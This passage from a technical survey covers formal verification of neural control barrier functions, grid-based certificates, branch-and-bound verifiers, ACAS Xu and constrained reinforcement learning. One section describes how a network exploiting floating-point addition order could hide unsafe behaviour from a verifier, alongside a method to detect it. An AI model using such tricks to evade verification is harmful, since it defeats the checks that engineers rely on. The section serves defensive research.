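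Verification time grows with the number of regions on the boundary. For a spacecraft with six state variables, the largest network had 207,405 boundary regions and took 3.9 hours to check. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a penalty during training when nearby boundary states activate different neurons. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the network still covered as much of the safe region. The *SEEV* verifier tries simple sufficient conditions first and solves the harder problems only where these fail. For a system with eight state variables, it finished in 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours.

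### A slope for the kink

Other verifiers assign ReLU a slope at zero, which makes its derivative a step function. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this lacks rigour. The theorem behind these checks requires a function whose derivative is continuous, and a step function is not.

They do not show a case in which this led to a wrong certificate, but we can construct one from the diamond. Suppose a network computes |x₁| as 2·max(0, x₁) − x₁. If we take ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, the slope of b in the x₁ direction at the top corner comes out as 1, so the action appears to affect b and a check at that point passes. In the original four-neuron network, the slopes of the two terms cancel, so the action has no effect and the check fails. The result of the check depends on how the network computes b, even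 though b is the same function in both cases.

The verifiers that Ren and colleagues criticise bound the derivative over whole regions instead of checking single points. These bounds can cover the slopes on both sides of a kink. For a fixed, locally Lipschitz closed loop, this is enough to prove safety, so the gap may be only in the published proofs, not in the results.

The condition that Ren and colleagues propose is simpler than the one from 2023. It starts from a closed loop x' = f(x) with a fixed policy. Consider each region that contains a full-sized piece of the boundary, not just an edge or corner of it, and let w be the gradient of b in that region. The safe set is forward invariant exactly when

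w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state in each such region, including the region's edges. Neighbouring regions share their edges, so the velocity at a kink has to pass the test for all of their gradients. At the top corner of the diamond, it would need both u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5.

The new method checks individual regions, so combinations of regions don't need separate checks. If ten regions meet at a point, it checks at most ten regions rather than their 1,023 combinations.

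The theorem and the algorithm keep some regularity assumptions:

- The closed loop must be locally Lipschitz.
- The safe set must be a regular closed set, which means that it consists of its interior and the edge of that interior, with no stray lines or points attached. In addition, b must be positive throughout the interior and zero only on the boundary. A ReLU network breaks this rule if its output is exactly zero throughout a region.
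- The boundary must be connected for the algorithm to find all of it. The algorithm locates one boundary region by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves from neighbour to neighbour.

A single connected piece of the boundary is enough if it separates the starting states from the unsafe set. But a trained network may also be negative on a small isolated region between them. The search can then find the edge of that region and never reach the boundary around the obstacle. SEEV makes a similar assumption, and repeats the search when the starting set or the unsafe set has several pieces.

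Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on systems with two to six state variables. Their method proved or disproved all 24 certificates, while the 2023 method verified five, all for the two-dimensional system. When both methods finished, the new one was faster in all but one case. Its running time still rose steeply, from 4 seconds for 32 neurons in two dimensions to 8.6 hours for two layers of 12 neurons in six dimensions.

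### Two cones at the tip of the triangle

The 2023 and 2025 conditions use different tangent cones. The Bouligand cone at a boundary state contains the velocities that, to first order, do not leave the set from that state. The stricter Clarke cone contains only velocities that also stay in the set, at least approximately, from all nearby states in the set. Zhang and colleagues call their cone the Clarke cone in the main text, but their appendix defines the Bouligand cone.

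In the steering example, the largest possible safe set is |y| ≥ x − 0.5, with a corner at (0.5, 0), the tip of the triangle of doomed states. A ReLU network can exactly represent the function b = |y| + 0.5 − x, which describes this set. From the tip, the vehicle can follow the upper edge with velocity (1, 1) or the lower edge with velocity (1, −1). Both velocities are in the Bouligand cone but not in the Clarke cone, because (1, 1) would lead out of the set from a state on the lower edge, and (1, −1) would do the same from the upper edge. To satisfy the Clarke condition, the vehicle would have to stop or reverse.

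For a continuous closed loop, however, a set passes one test at every boundary state exactly when it passes the other at every boundary state. Suppose the velocity is in the Bouligand cone at every boundary state. As boundary states approach a corner, their velocities converge to the corner's velocity by continuity. The corner's velocity therefore approximately satisfies the Bouligand condition at all nearby boundary states, which is what the Clarke cone requires. Conversely, every velocity in the Clarke cone is also in the Bouligand cone.

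A continuous steering policy fails both tests, because the two edges require different actions where they meet. The rule that switches at y = 0 passes the Bouligand test at every boundary state but fails the Clarke test at the tip. The Clarke test thus rejects a set that a switching policy can protect. The theorem behind the test is still correct, because it covers only locally Lipschitz closed loops.

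The Bouligand test does not prove that a switching policy is safe. Suppose a vehicle on a line must stay at x ≤ 0, and its policy is to drive right at speed 1 everywhere except at x = 0, where it stops. The velocity at the only boundary state is zero, so the test passes. But a vehicle that starts at x = −1 can cross the boundary along the path x = t − 1. This path departs from the policy only at t = 1, and common definitions of a trajectory under a discontinuous policy allow departures at single instants. Zhang and colleagues state their invariance result for any control policy, without requiring continuity, so as written it covers this one.

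Their safety filter avoids this problem by acting before the state reaches the boundary. It requires b' ≥ −α(b) inside the set as well, using the gradient of the region in which the state lies. In the steering example, let α(b) = 10b and suppose the learned policy always proposes u = 0. A vehicle at y = 0.01 drives straight until x = 0.41. From there the filter sets u = 1 − 10b, which never exceeds the limit of 1, and the vehicle passes the wall at y = 0.5003. A vehicle at y = −0.01 passes at −0.5003. The filter works even though no differentiable barrier can exist for this example, but its output jumps at y = 0, where two different corrections are equally small.

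### Smooth networks and unions of sets

A smooth activation function such as tanh avoids kinks, but smooth networks used to be harder to verify. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues' method checked a ReLU network for the aircraft in under five minutes, while dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours on a tanh network of the same size.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, narrow this gap. They define a CBF as continuously differentiable and use tanh in all their experiments. Their program divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex it calculates linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its gradient and the dynamics, and combines them into bounds on the CBF condition. If the lower bound is non-negative, the condition holds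 throughout the simplex. If the upper bound is negative at a state in the safe set, the network fails the condition. Otherwise the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the check on the smaller simplices.

This took 145 seconds for a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. Difficulty doesn't depend only on network size, since another network with two layers of 64 neurons needed three million simplices and 36 minutes.

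The check covers the whole safe set, not just its boundary, with α(b) = b. If every action satisfies this condition, b cannot shrink faster than exp(−t), so a trajectory that starts with b > 0 never reaches the boundary, even if the policy jumps. A smooth barrier, if one exists, can therefore guarantee safety under a discontinuous policy. No smooth barrier exists in the steering example, so no tanh network of any size can provide one.

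Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, construct the barrier by linear programming instead of training it. With the controller fixed, they approximate the closed loop with a small ReLU network. Because this approximation is linear in each region, a linear program can find a piecewise linear barrier for it. They repeat this for several functions α and take the maximum of the resulting barriers, whose safe set is the union of the individual safe sets. The union is forward invariant if each set is forward invariant under the same closed loop.

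The steering set is also a union, but its two parts need different policies, so this result does not cover it.

A final check uses the original dynamics to test whether every state on each flat piece, or facet, of the boundary has a permitted action that keeps that facet's barrier from falling. If the check fails, the program adds uncertainty to the approximate model around the failure and solves the linear program again. The whole procedure took 46 seconds for a pendulum, 80 seconds for a second two-dimensional system and 24 minutes for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables. The networks that approximated the dynamics had 8, 20 and 15 neurons respectively.

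Samanipour and Poonawala do not describe a separate test for the corners where facets meet. With actions limited to −5 ≤ u ≤ 5, all four facets of the diamond pass the final check, because the check allows adjacent facets to use different actions at the corner they share. The earlier linear program gives some protection because it requires the barrier condition to hold in every region under one continuous controller, so the same velocity must satisfy all the gradients at a corner. But the program uses approximate dynamics, and the final check does not confirm that one velocity satisfies all the gradients under the real dynamics.

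The table compares the conditions on the two sets, with |u| ≤ 5 for the diamond and |u| ≤ 1 for the steering example.

| Check | Requirement at a kink | Diamond | Steering set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient wherever it exists | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | An action that stays in one adjoining region without lowering b there | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ren and colleagues | One velocity that passes the test for every adjoining gradient | Rejects under every locally Lipschitz policy | Rejects under every locally Lipschitz policy |
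| Final check of Samanipour and Poonawala | A possibly different action for each facet | Accepts | Accepts |

Accepting the diamond is always wrong. Accepting the steering set is right if the question is whether every state has a safe plan, but wrong if the question is whether a continuous policy can keep the system inside the set.

### One function for safety and arrival

Engineers use a control Lyapunov function to prove that a system reaches its target, which a barrier function does not prove. *Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function* (Romdlony and Jayawardhana, 2016) proposed combining the two into a single function W. W is high in the unsafe set and low around that set, and some action can reduce it at every state outside the unsafe set except the target. A system that always takes such an action moves towards the target and cannot enter the unsafe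 set, because W would have to increase.

In a published comment on that paper, Braun and Kellett (2020) pointed out that no function can meet the definition when the unsafe set is bounded, as a pillar is. In the plane, the reason is the same as for navigation functions. The gradient of W must be zero at some state besides the target. At that state, the rate of change of W is zero for every velocity, so no action can reduce W.

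This argument depends only on the shape of the unsafe set and the smoothness of W. It still applies if the robot can move in any direction at any speed, and if the policy is allowed to switch.

For example, suppose the target is the origin and the pillar has radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3), as in the earlier example of a robot stuck behind an obstacle. Let d be the distance from the pillar's centre, and let

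W = ½(x₁² + x₂²)·(1 + 1/(d² − 2.25)).

This function is zero at the target and grows without limit at the edge of the pillar. Its gradient is also zero at about (0, 5.30), behind the pillar. Changing the weight of the second term moves this point but cannot remove it.

Using separate functions for safety and arrival does not avoid the problem. A pair of functions is strictly compatible if, at every safe state except the target, a single action satisfies both conditions with some margin. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) prove in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* that such a pair exists exactly when a single smooth function can certify both properties. No such function exists around a pillar, so every pair has a state where no action satisfies both conditions with a margin. With V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 and the usual barrier for the pillar, this happens at the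 saddle at (0, 4.5).

*Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) looks for conditions under which barrier functions and joint certificates must exist. A converse theorem derives a certificate from the behaviour it is meant to certify. Such results are useful before training because they can show whether there is a certificate for the network to learn.

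Zubov's equation, named after the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, gives a certificate for a closed loop that already exists. It requires W' = −φ(x)(1 − W), where W is zero at the target and φ is a chosen function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For the system x' = −x + x³ and φ = 2x², the solution is W = x², because

W' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

The set where W < 1 is the interval between −1 and 1, which contains exactly the starting states that converge to zero.

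Even a network that solves this equation accurately cannot certify all the safe states around a pillar, because no smooth closed loop reaches the target from all of them. The certified set must exclude some states, such as those on the curve that leads to the saddle behind the pillar.

### What training such a function produces

Training can appear to succeed even when no valid combined function exists. Suppose the robot's speed is at most 1 and the training loss requires some action to reduce W at a rate of at least 0.1, except very close to the target. For the function W with the saddle at (0, 5.30), this condition fails only where the gradient is shorter than 0.1, an area of about 0.0013 around the saddle. If training uses 10,000 random states from a 12-by-12 square centred on the target, there is a 92% chance that none falls in this area. The loss for this condition would then be zero,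 although no smooth function can satisfy the condition everywhere.

A verifier that covers every state would find the violation. SEEV adds violating states to the training data as counterexamples and retrains the network, which can repair an ordinary barrier function. For a smooth combined function around a pillar, this loop can never end in a proof, because retraining can move the point where the gradient is zero but not remove it.

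The trained function may still prove safety. Safety only requires W to stay below a chosen level, so the condition needs to hold on the boundary of the safe set, not at every state on the way to the target. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained their spacecraft barrier with a published method for neural Lyapunov–barrier functions, then verified only the safety conditions. In that benchmark, the spacecraft has to stay within a fixed distance of its target, with no obstacle in between. The argument about pillars therefore does not rule out a combined function there, but they did not check whether the spacecraft reaches its target.

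Around a pillar, a combined function can exist if it has a kink. Let W be the length of the shortest route to the target around a slightly enlarged pillar. A robot that can move in any direction always reduces W by following a shortest route. Directly behind the pillar, the left and right routes are equally long, so W has a ridge there, which a ReLU network can reproduce but a smooth tanh network cannot. Where this ridge meets the edge of the enlarged pillar, the two routes start in opposite directions. Either route reduces W, but no single velocity reduces W according to the gradients on both sides, and a policy that follows the shortest route must change direction discontinuously.

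## Neural network verification: Lipschitz constants, convex enclosures and rounding

A verifier can check the policy network as well as the certificate. In the steering example, two ReLU neurons reproduce the clipped ramp with Lipschitz constant L exactly:

u = max(0, Ly + 1) − max(0, Ly − 1) − 1.

For L = 10, a verifier can prove that this network steers fully left whenever y is at least 0.1 and fully right whenever y is at most −0.1. These properties describe single actions rather than whole trajectories, so they don't rule out a collision, and the vehicle still hits the wall from about one start in 4,000.

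The verifier has to analyze the closed loop to prove safety. In the steering example, every continuous policy collides from some starting state, so a sound verifier either finds such a state or stops without an answer.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier that returns one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown. Before attempting a proof, the verifier looks for a counterexample by moving many inputs, each in the direction that reduces the safety margin fastest. For the ramp, this direction always points towards the colliding starts, because a vehicle that starts closer to the centre also arrives closer to the middle of the wall. The search is likely to find a collision much sooner than random testing. An unknown result is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the system is unsafe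 or that the proof needs more time.

### Checking a grid of states

The grid check from the introduction is one way to cover every state. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applies it to discrete-time systems x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, ω_t), where ω_t is a random disturbance. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function V whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches a target region. If such a function exists, the system reaches the region with probability 1.

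The grid must have a point within distance τ of every state, where distance is the sum of the differences in the coordinates. At each grid point x outside the target region, the verifier checks that

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here E is the average over the disturbance, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

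The formula for K combines the changes that can occur between a grid point and a state at distance τ. The action changes by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. The next state therefore changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and the value of V there changes by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. The value of V at the current state also changes by at most L_V·τ, which accounts for the final "+ 1" in the formula.

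Suppose that L_f and L_V are both 1 and V falls by 0.1 on average at each step. The check can then pass only if τ is less than 0.1/(L_π + 2). In d dimensions, the points of a square grid must be at most 2τ/d apart for every state to be within τ of one of them. A box with sides of length 2 therefore needs about (10d·(L_π + 2))^d points.

| Policy's Lipschitz constant | Grid points, 2 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
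|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 6 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 58,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 190,000 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2,000 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Lechner and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth with dimension. They tested two systems with two state variables each, using τ = 0.002 for one and τ = 0.01 for the other. They also penalised large Lipschitz constants when training the policies.

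Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a similar penalty and explain that it allows a coarser grid. In the steering example, reducing L from 20 to 10 removes about 70% of the grid points in two dimensions but raises the collision rate, as calculated earlier.

Žikelić and colleagues justify using Lipschitz constants by arguing that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is Lipschitz. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) repeats the argument. The claim is false in general. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but not Lipschitz. The error is harmless for ReLU networks, which are always Lipschitz, and Žikelić and colleagues separately assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz. But a policy like the earlier u =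 2√y is continuous and has no finite K, so no grid is fine enough to check it.

Even for a network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For the two-neuron ramp this gives 2L, because it adds the two neurons' slopes even though they have opposite signs in the output.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 to get tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For a network with one hidden layer, their bound is the average of the simple bound and the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its ReLUs. Without ReLUs, the ramp network would output 1 for every y, so its Lipschitz constant would be 0. Averaging this with the simple bound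 of 2L gives L, the exact value. Badings and colleagues also weight each neuron according to its effect on the output. In their two-neuron example, the two improvements together reduce the bound from 10 to 4, which is also exact.

### Guarantees below 100 per cent

Žikelić and colleagues extend the supermartingale method to systems that must reach a target without entering an unsafe set. Their certificate V must be at most 1 at every initial state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and it must fall on average until the system reaches the target. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ times its initial value is at most 1/λ. The system therefore enters the unsafe set with probability at most 1 − p. The method excludes p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − p) is then undefined.

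Without random disturbances, a decrease in the expected value of V is a decrease in V itself, so V could never rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p). A certificate for any p above zero would then prove that every starting state is safe. No continuous policy in the steering example can have such a certificate, even for p = 0.01.

Random disturbances change this. Suppose a gust at the start shifts the vehicle sideways by an amount drawn uniformly from [−0.05, 0.05]. For the ramp with L = 10, the colliding strip is about 0.0005 wide, so the vehicle collides with probability at most 0.0005/0.1, or 0.5%, whatever its intended start. A continuous policy can therefore be 99.5% safe from every start, and the topological argument does not rule out a certificate of 99% safety.

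Žikelić and colleagues tested a task in which an agent must reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. They trained a policy and certificate that guarantee success with probability 90.4%. For an inverted pendulum and a simpler two-dimensional system, the guarantees were 92.1% and 93.3%. They also tried to certify policies they had trained only briefly. Training a certificate while keeping the policy fixed failed on all three tasks, but training both together produced a guarantee of 80.9% for the obstacle task.

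A higher guaranteed probability p requires a steeper certificate. V must rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe set, so its Lipschitz constant is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/D, where D is the distance between the two sets. In the steering example D is 1, so the constant must be at least 9 for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999,999 for 99.9999%. The grid must become finer in proportion.

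Badings and colleagues reduce this burden by training the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm's Lipschitz constant must be at least ln(1/(1 − p))/D, which is only 13.8 for a 99.9999% guarantee in the steering example. The condition that V falls on average becomes stricter, but the lower constant matters more in practice. In their worked example for 99.99%, the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. Their verifier also refines the grid only around points where finer spacing could make the check pass. With these changes, they verified guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

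### Bounds for one box at a time

The grid formula uses the policy's steepest slope everywhere, even where the policy is flat. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier described by Li and colleagues, needs no global Lipschitz constant. Like Vertovec and colleagues' program for smooth barriers, it computes linear bounds on small pieces of the state space, here boxes, and splits any box whose bounds are inconclusive (branch-and-bound).

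The linear bounds come from enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In the ramp network with L = 10 and y between −1 and 1, the first neuron's input z lies between −9 and 11, so its output lies below the line from (−9, 0) to (11, 11) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. With the best choice of α for the second neuron, the upper bound on u is 5.05, although the true maximum is 1.

Splitting tightens the bound quickly. Both neurons are active for all y between 0.1 and 1, so the bound needs no approximation and is exactly 1. Only boxes that overlap the ramp between −0.1 and 0.1 need further splits, so a steep slope adds work only where it occurs. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once.

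Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, instead build networks with a chosen Lipschitz constant. This structure also bounds the second and third derivatives, which makes the estimates for small boxes much tighter. For a box with four state variables, sides of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, their worst-case number of boxes is proportional to 1.6 × 10¹³·K⁴ if the verifier uses only a Lipschitz constant K, and to 1.6 × 10⁷·H² if it uses a bound H on the second derivative.

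This result requires the function under test to be smooth. The condition that the certificate decreases involves the policy, which has kinks because the action is limited, so Wei and colleagues derive a separate bound for this condition. Their K for it includes the policy's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the effect of the action on the dynamics.

In tests, checking this condition took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum (two state variables), 13 seconds for a pole on a cart (four), 8.4 minutes for a quadrotor (six) and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight). Halving the certificate's Lipschitz constant reduced the time for the arm to 5.1 hours. For the same check, alpha-beta-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum and failed with errors on the other five systems. None of the six tasks includes an obstacle, so the timings do not show how the method performs when a policy has to choose which side of an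 obstacle to pass.

The tolerance also affects what the check proves. The algorithm reports success once its upper and lower bounds on the function's minimum differ by no more than the tolerance, so a function that falls to −0.001 can pass. For a strict proof, an engineer can instead check that the function is at least 0.001 everywhere.

### Reachable positions on both sides of the wall

A verifier can also track the vehicle's possible states over time. Given a box of possible states, it calculates a box that contains every possible next state, then repeats the step from the new box. Li and colleagues describe this use of their bounds. Because each box is convex, it also includes any gap between the reachable states.

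The gap matters for the switching rule "u = 1 if y ≥ 0, otherwise u = −1". A vehicle that starts between y = −1 and y = 1 reaches the wall's forward position either between y = 1 and y = 2 or between y = −2 and y = −1. The smallest interval that contains both groups runs from −2 to 2 and covers the entire wall. The policy is safe, but no verifier can prove it from this interval or from other convex shapes that contain both groups.

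Splitting the starting positions into smaller boxes does not solve the problem either. Suppose the controller updates its action every 0.1 units of time and the vehicle starts between −0.001 and 0.001. The possible actions are −1 and 1, which the verifier encloses in the interval from −1 to 1. The next positions appear to lie anywhere between −0.101 and 0.101. This interval also contains y = 0, so the verifier encloses the actions in the same way at the next step, and after ten steps the interval of positions runs from −1.001 to 1.001. Splitting the interval after each step also fails, because the verifier has already added positions near zero that no vehicle can occupy.

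Splitting the box by action works. The verifier applies u = 1 to the part with y ≥ 0 and u = −1 to the part with y ≤ 0, and keeps the two results separate. After one step, the vehicle is either between 0.1 and 0.101 or between −0.101 and −0.1. After ten steps, both sets of positions are clear of the wall.

In alpha-beta-CROWN, we can express this as one condition per action. "If y ≥ 0, the safety condition holds with u = 1" is equivalent to "y < 0, or the safety condition holds with u = 1". Li and colleagues explain how to check such either-or statements. Each condition contains a single constant action, so the jump causes no difficulty and the verifier never needs a Lipschitz constant for the whole policy.

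Each choice can double the number of pieces. A vehicle that passes ten walls may need 1,024 pieces, and one that passes twenty may need more than a million. The verifier can merge two pieces once the vehicle is past a wall, because the gap between them no longer contains an obstacle. If it merges them too early, the false alarm returns. With more state variables, the border between two actions is often a curved surface that runs through many boxes, and the verifier has to treat each of those boxes as two cases.

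No amount of splitting can prove a continuous policy safe, because some positions near the centre lead to a collision. A convex enclosure that covers the wall can therefore come from either a safe policy that jumps or an unsafe continuous one. To distinguish them, the verifier has to split by action or run a vehicle from a suspect starting position.

### Controllers that choose the best score

Many learned controllers use a network to score each action in a short list, then take the action with the best score. The scores vary continuously with the state, but the action jumps where the top two scores are equal. In the steering example, a score of y for left and −y for right gives the switching rule, with ties going to the left.

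Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1, but the policy has no Lipschitz constant, so the grid formula does not apply. Using the scores' constant instead would be unsound. At a grid point with y slightly below zero, the verifier would test u = −1 and treat nearby states as having similar actions, but the action for y slightly above zero is u = 1.

The best-known networks of this kind come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored the scores for these advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes the distance between the two aircraft, their relative direction and heading, and their speeds. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory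 and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

These networks became a standard test for verifiers, mostly for properties of the scores. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked in *Reluplex* whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Lower scores are better in ACAS Xu, so the requirement is sensible, but meeting it does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other.

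In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately and turn ideally, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They rounded the states that the networks receive, so the advisory is constant within each small cell of states. They then worked backwards from collisions to see whether any could have begun from a permitted starting state. When they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller, and eventually found starting states from which the original networks, without rounding, also caused collisions.

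Because each cell has a single advisory, this method needs no Lipschitz constant and does not average actions across a jump. The policy is already discontinuous, so the collisions are not a case of the topological obstruction. A discontinuous policy can still jump in the wrong place, and checking its trajectories shows whether it does.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding error made two verifiers unsound, and presented an efficient way to find inputs that demonstrate the unsoundness.

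Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations and correctly bound the network's exact real-valued output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these bounds need not hold for the deployed network, because the order of additions can change its output. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

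An attacker can use this difference to hide behaviour from a verifier. In the steering example, suppose a few extra neurons compute t = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ and add 2(1 − t) to the policy's output before the controller limits it to between −1 and 1. In real arithmetic t is 1, so the addition has no effect. On a computer that adds from left to right, t is 0 and the output rises by 2, so the vehicle always steers fully left. It hits the wall from every start between −1 and −0.5, a quarter of all starts. A correct proof about the real-valued policy would not reveal these collisions.

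Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and then change their behaviour. Every verifier they tested gave wrong bounds for the deployed versions. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits through each operation, can bound the deployed output if the order that gives the extreme results is known. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies at random. Cordeiro and colleagues described a similar problem in the same year and called it the implementation gap.

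Rounding error is usually small in a network that nobody has tampered with. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, by about (n − 1)·ε times the sum of their absolute values, where ε is the largest relative error of one operation. For 128 numbers between −1 and 1 in single precision, the error is at most about 0.001. An engineer can add up these bounds through the layers and require the proof to hold with a margin larger than the total.

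The hidden switch can be detected by the same calculation. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, the error limit is about 4, while the true value is 1, so no proof with a reasonable margin would pass. The limits become very conservative in large networks because many small errors could in principle add up. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly, as an alternative with a bounded rounding error.

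Rounding can also make an unsafe policy safe. Suppose the vehicle uses the ramp with L = 10, but its position sensor rounds to the nearest of ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on, and reports 0.05 at the exact centre. From y = 0, the vehicle moves left at speed 0.5 and reaches y = 0.1 after 0.2 units of time. The sensor then reports 0.15, so the vehicle moves left at full speed and passes the wall at y = 0.9. By symmetry, a vehicle that starts just to the right of the centre passes at about −0.9, and vehicles that start anywhere else pass further out. The rounded policy jumps at y = 0, so no start leads to a collision. A verifier that treated the sensor as exact would wrongly report a collision from y = 0.

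## Safe reinforcement learning proofs: averaged constraints, smooth models and connected safe regions

Safe reinforcement learning aims to produce a safe policy, whereas a verifier checks an existing one. Sometimes it also aims to keep the system safe during learning. In the steering example, every continuous policy hits the wall from some start. The theorems of safe reinforcement learning do not contradict this, because they either guarantee less than safety from every start or allow discontinuous or randomised policies.

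### Constraints that hold on average

Many algorithms treat safety as a constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. Time runs in discrete steps and transitions may be random. The policy should maximise expected total reward while another expected total, such as the time spent in safe states, meets a required minimum. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t.

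The usual training method drops the constraint and instead maximises the reward plus λ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the required level, where λ ≥ 0 is called a Lagrange multiplier. For any λ, this maximum is at least as high as the best reward the constraint allows. The duality gap is the smallest difference between the two over all choices of λ.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that there is no gap if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. This is not obvious because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the reward and the constraints are not concave functions of the policy. The proof instead describes each policy by its occupation measure,

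ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s while taking action a. Expected totals are linear in ρ. The key step averages the occupation measures of two policies and uses a 1988 theorem by Vivek Borkar to conclude that some policy has the averaged measure.

That policy usually has to randomise. Suppose the steering vehicle starts at y = 0 and acts in steps of 0.1, and we average "always left" and "always right" with equal weight. Both policies visit the starting state, so the combined policy chooses left or right there with equal probability. After one step the vehicle is at y = 0.1 or y = −0.1. Only one of the original policies visits each of these states, so the combined policy keeps going in the same direction. It is memoryless and always misses the wall. A deterministic policy cannot randomise, and averaging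 the two actions gives u = 0, which drives the vehicle into the middle of the wall.

If we allow only deterministic policies, a duality gap can appear. Suppose that passing on the right earns 1 and passing on the left earns 0, but at most half of the runs may pass on the right. A policy that chooses by coin toss earns 0.5 on average, while a deterministic policy has to pass on the left every time and earns 0. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on the constraint, "always left" scores 0.5λ and "always right" scores 1 − 0.5λ. The higher of these scores is smallest at λ = 1, where both are 0.5. The gap between this value and the best achievable reward is therefore 0 for randomised policies and 0.5 for deterministic ones.

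Even with randomised policies, the optimal multiplier may produce the wrong policy. At λ = 1, an algorithm may settle on "always right", which has the same Lagrangian value as the coin toss but violates the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the multiplier part of the state, so that its value can change during a run.

Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to neural networks that can approximate every policy to within ε. The distance between two policies is the integral of |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| over all actions, at the state where it is largest. The loss in reward is then at most

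(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁·B)·ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the rewards for the task and the constraints, and λ contains the prices for a slightly stricter problem. A policy that switches from left to right at y = 0 causes difficulty here. The two action distributions do not overlap, so the distance between them is 2. If a network's action probabilities vary continuously with the state, they must differ from one of these distributions by at least about 1 near the switch. With ε = 1, the bound allows a loss of at least B₀/(1 − γ), which is as much as any policy can earn. The network may still perform well on average, but this theorem does not prove it.

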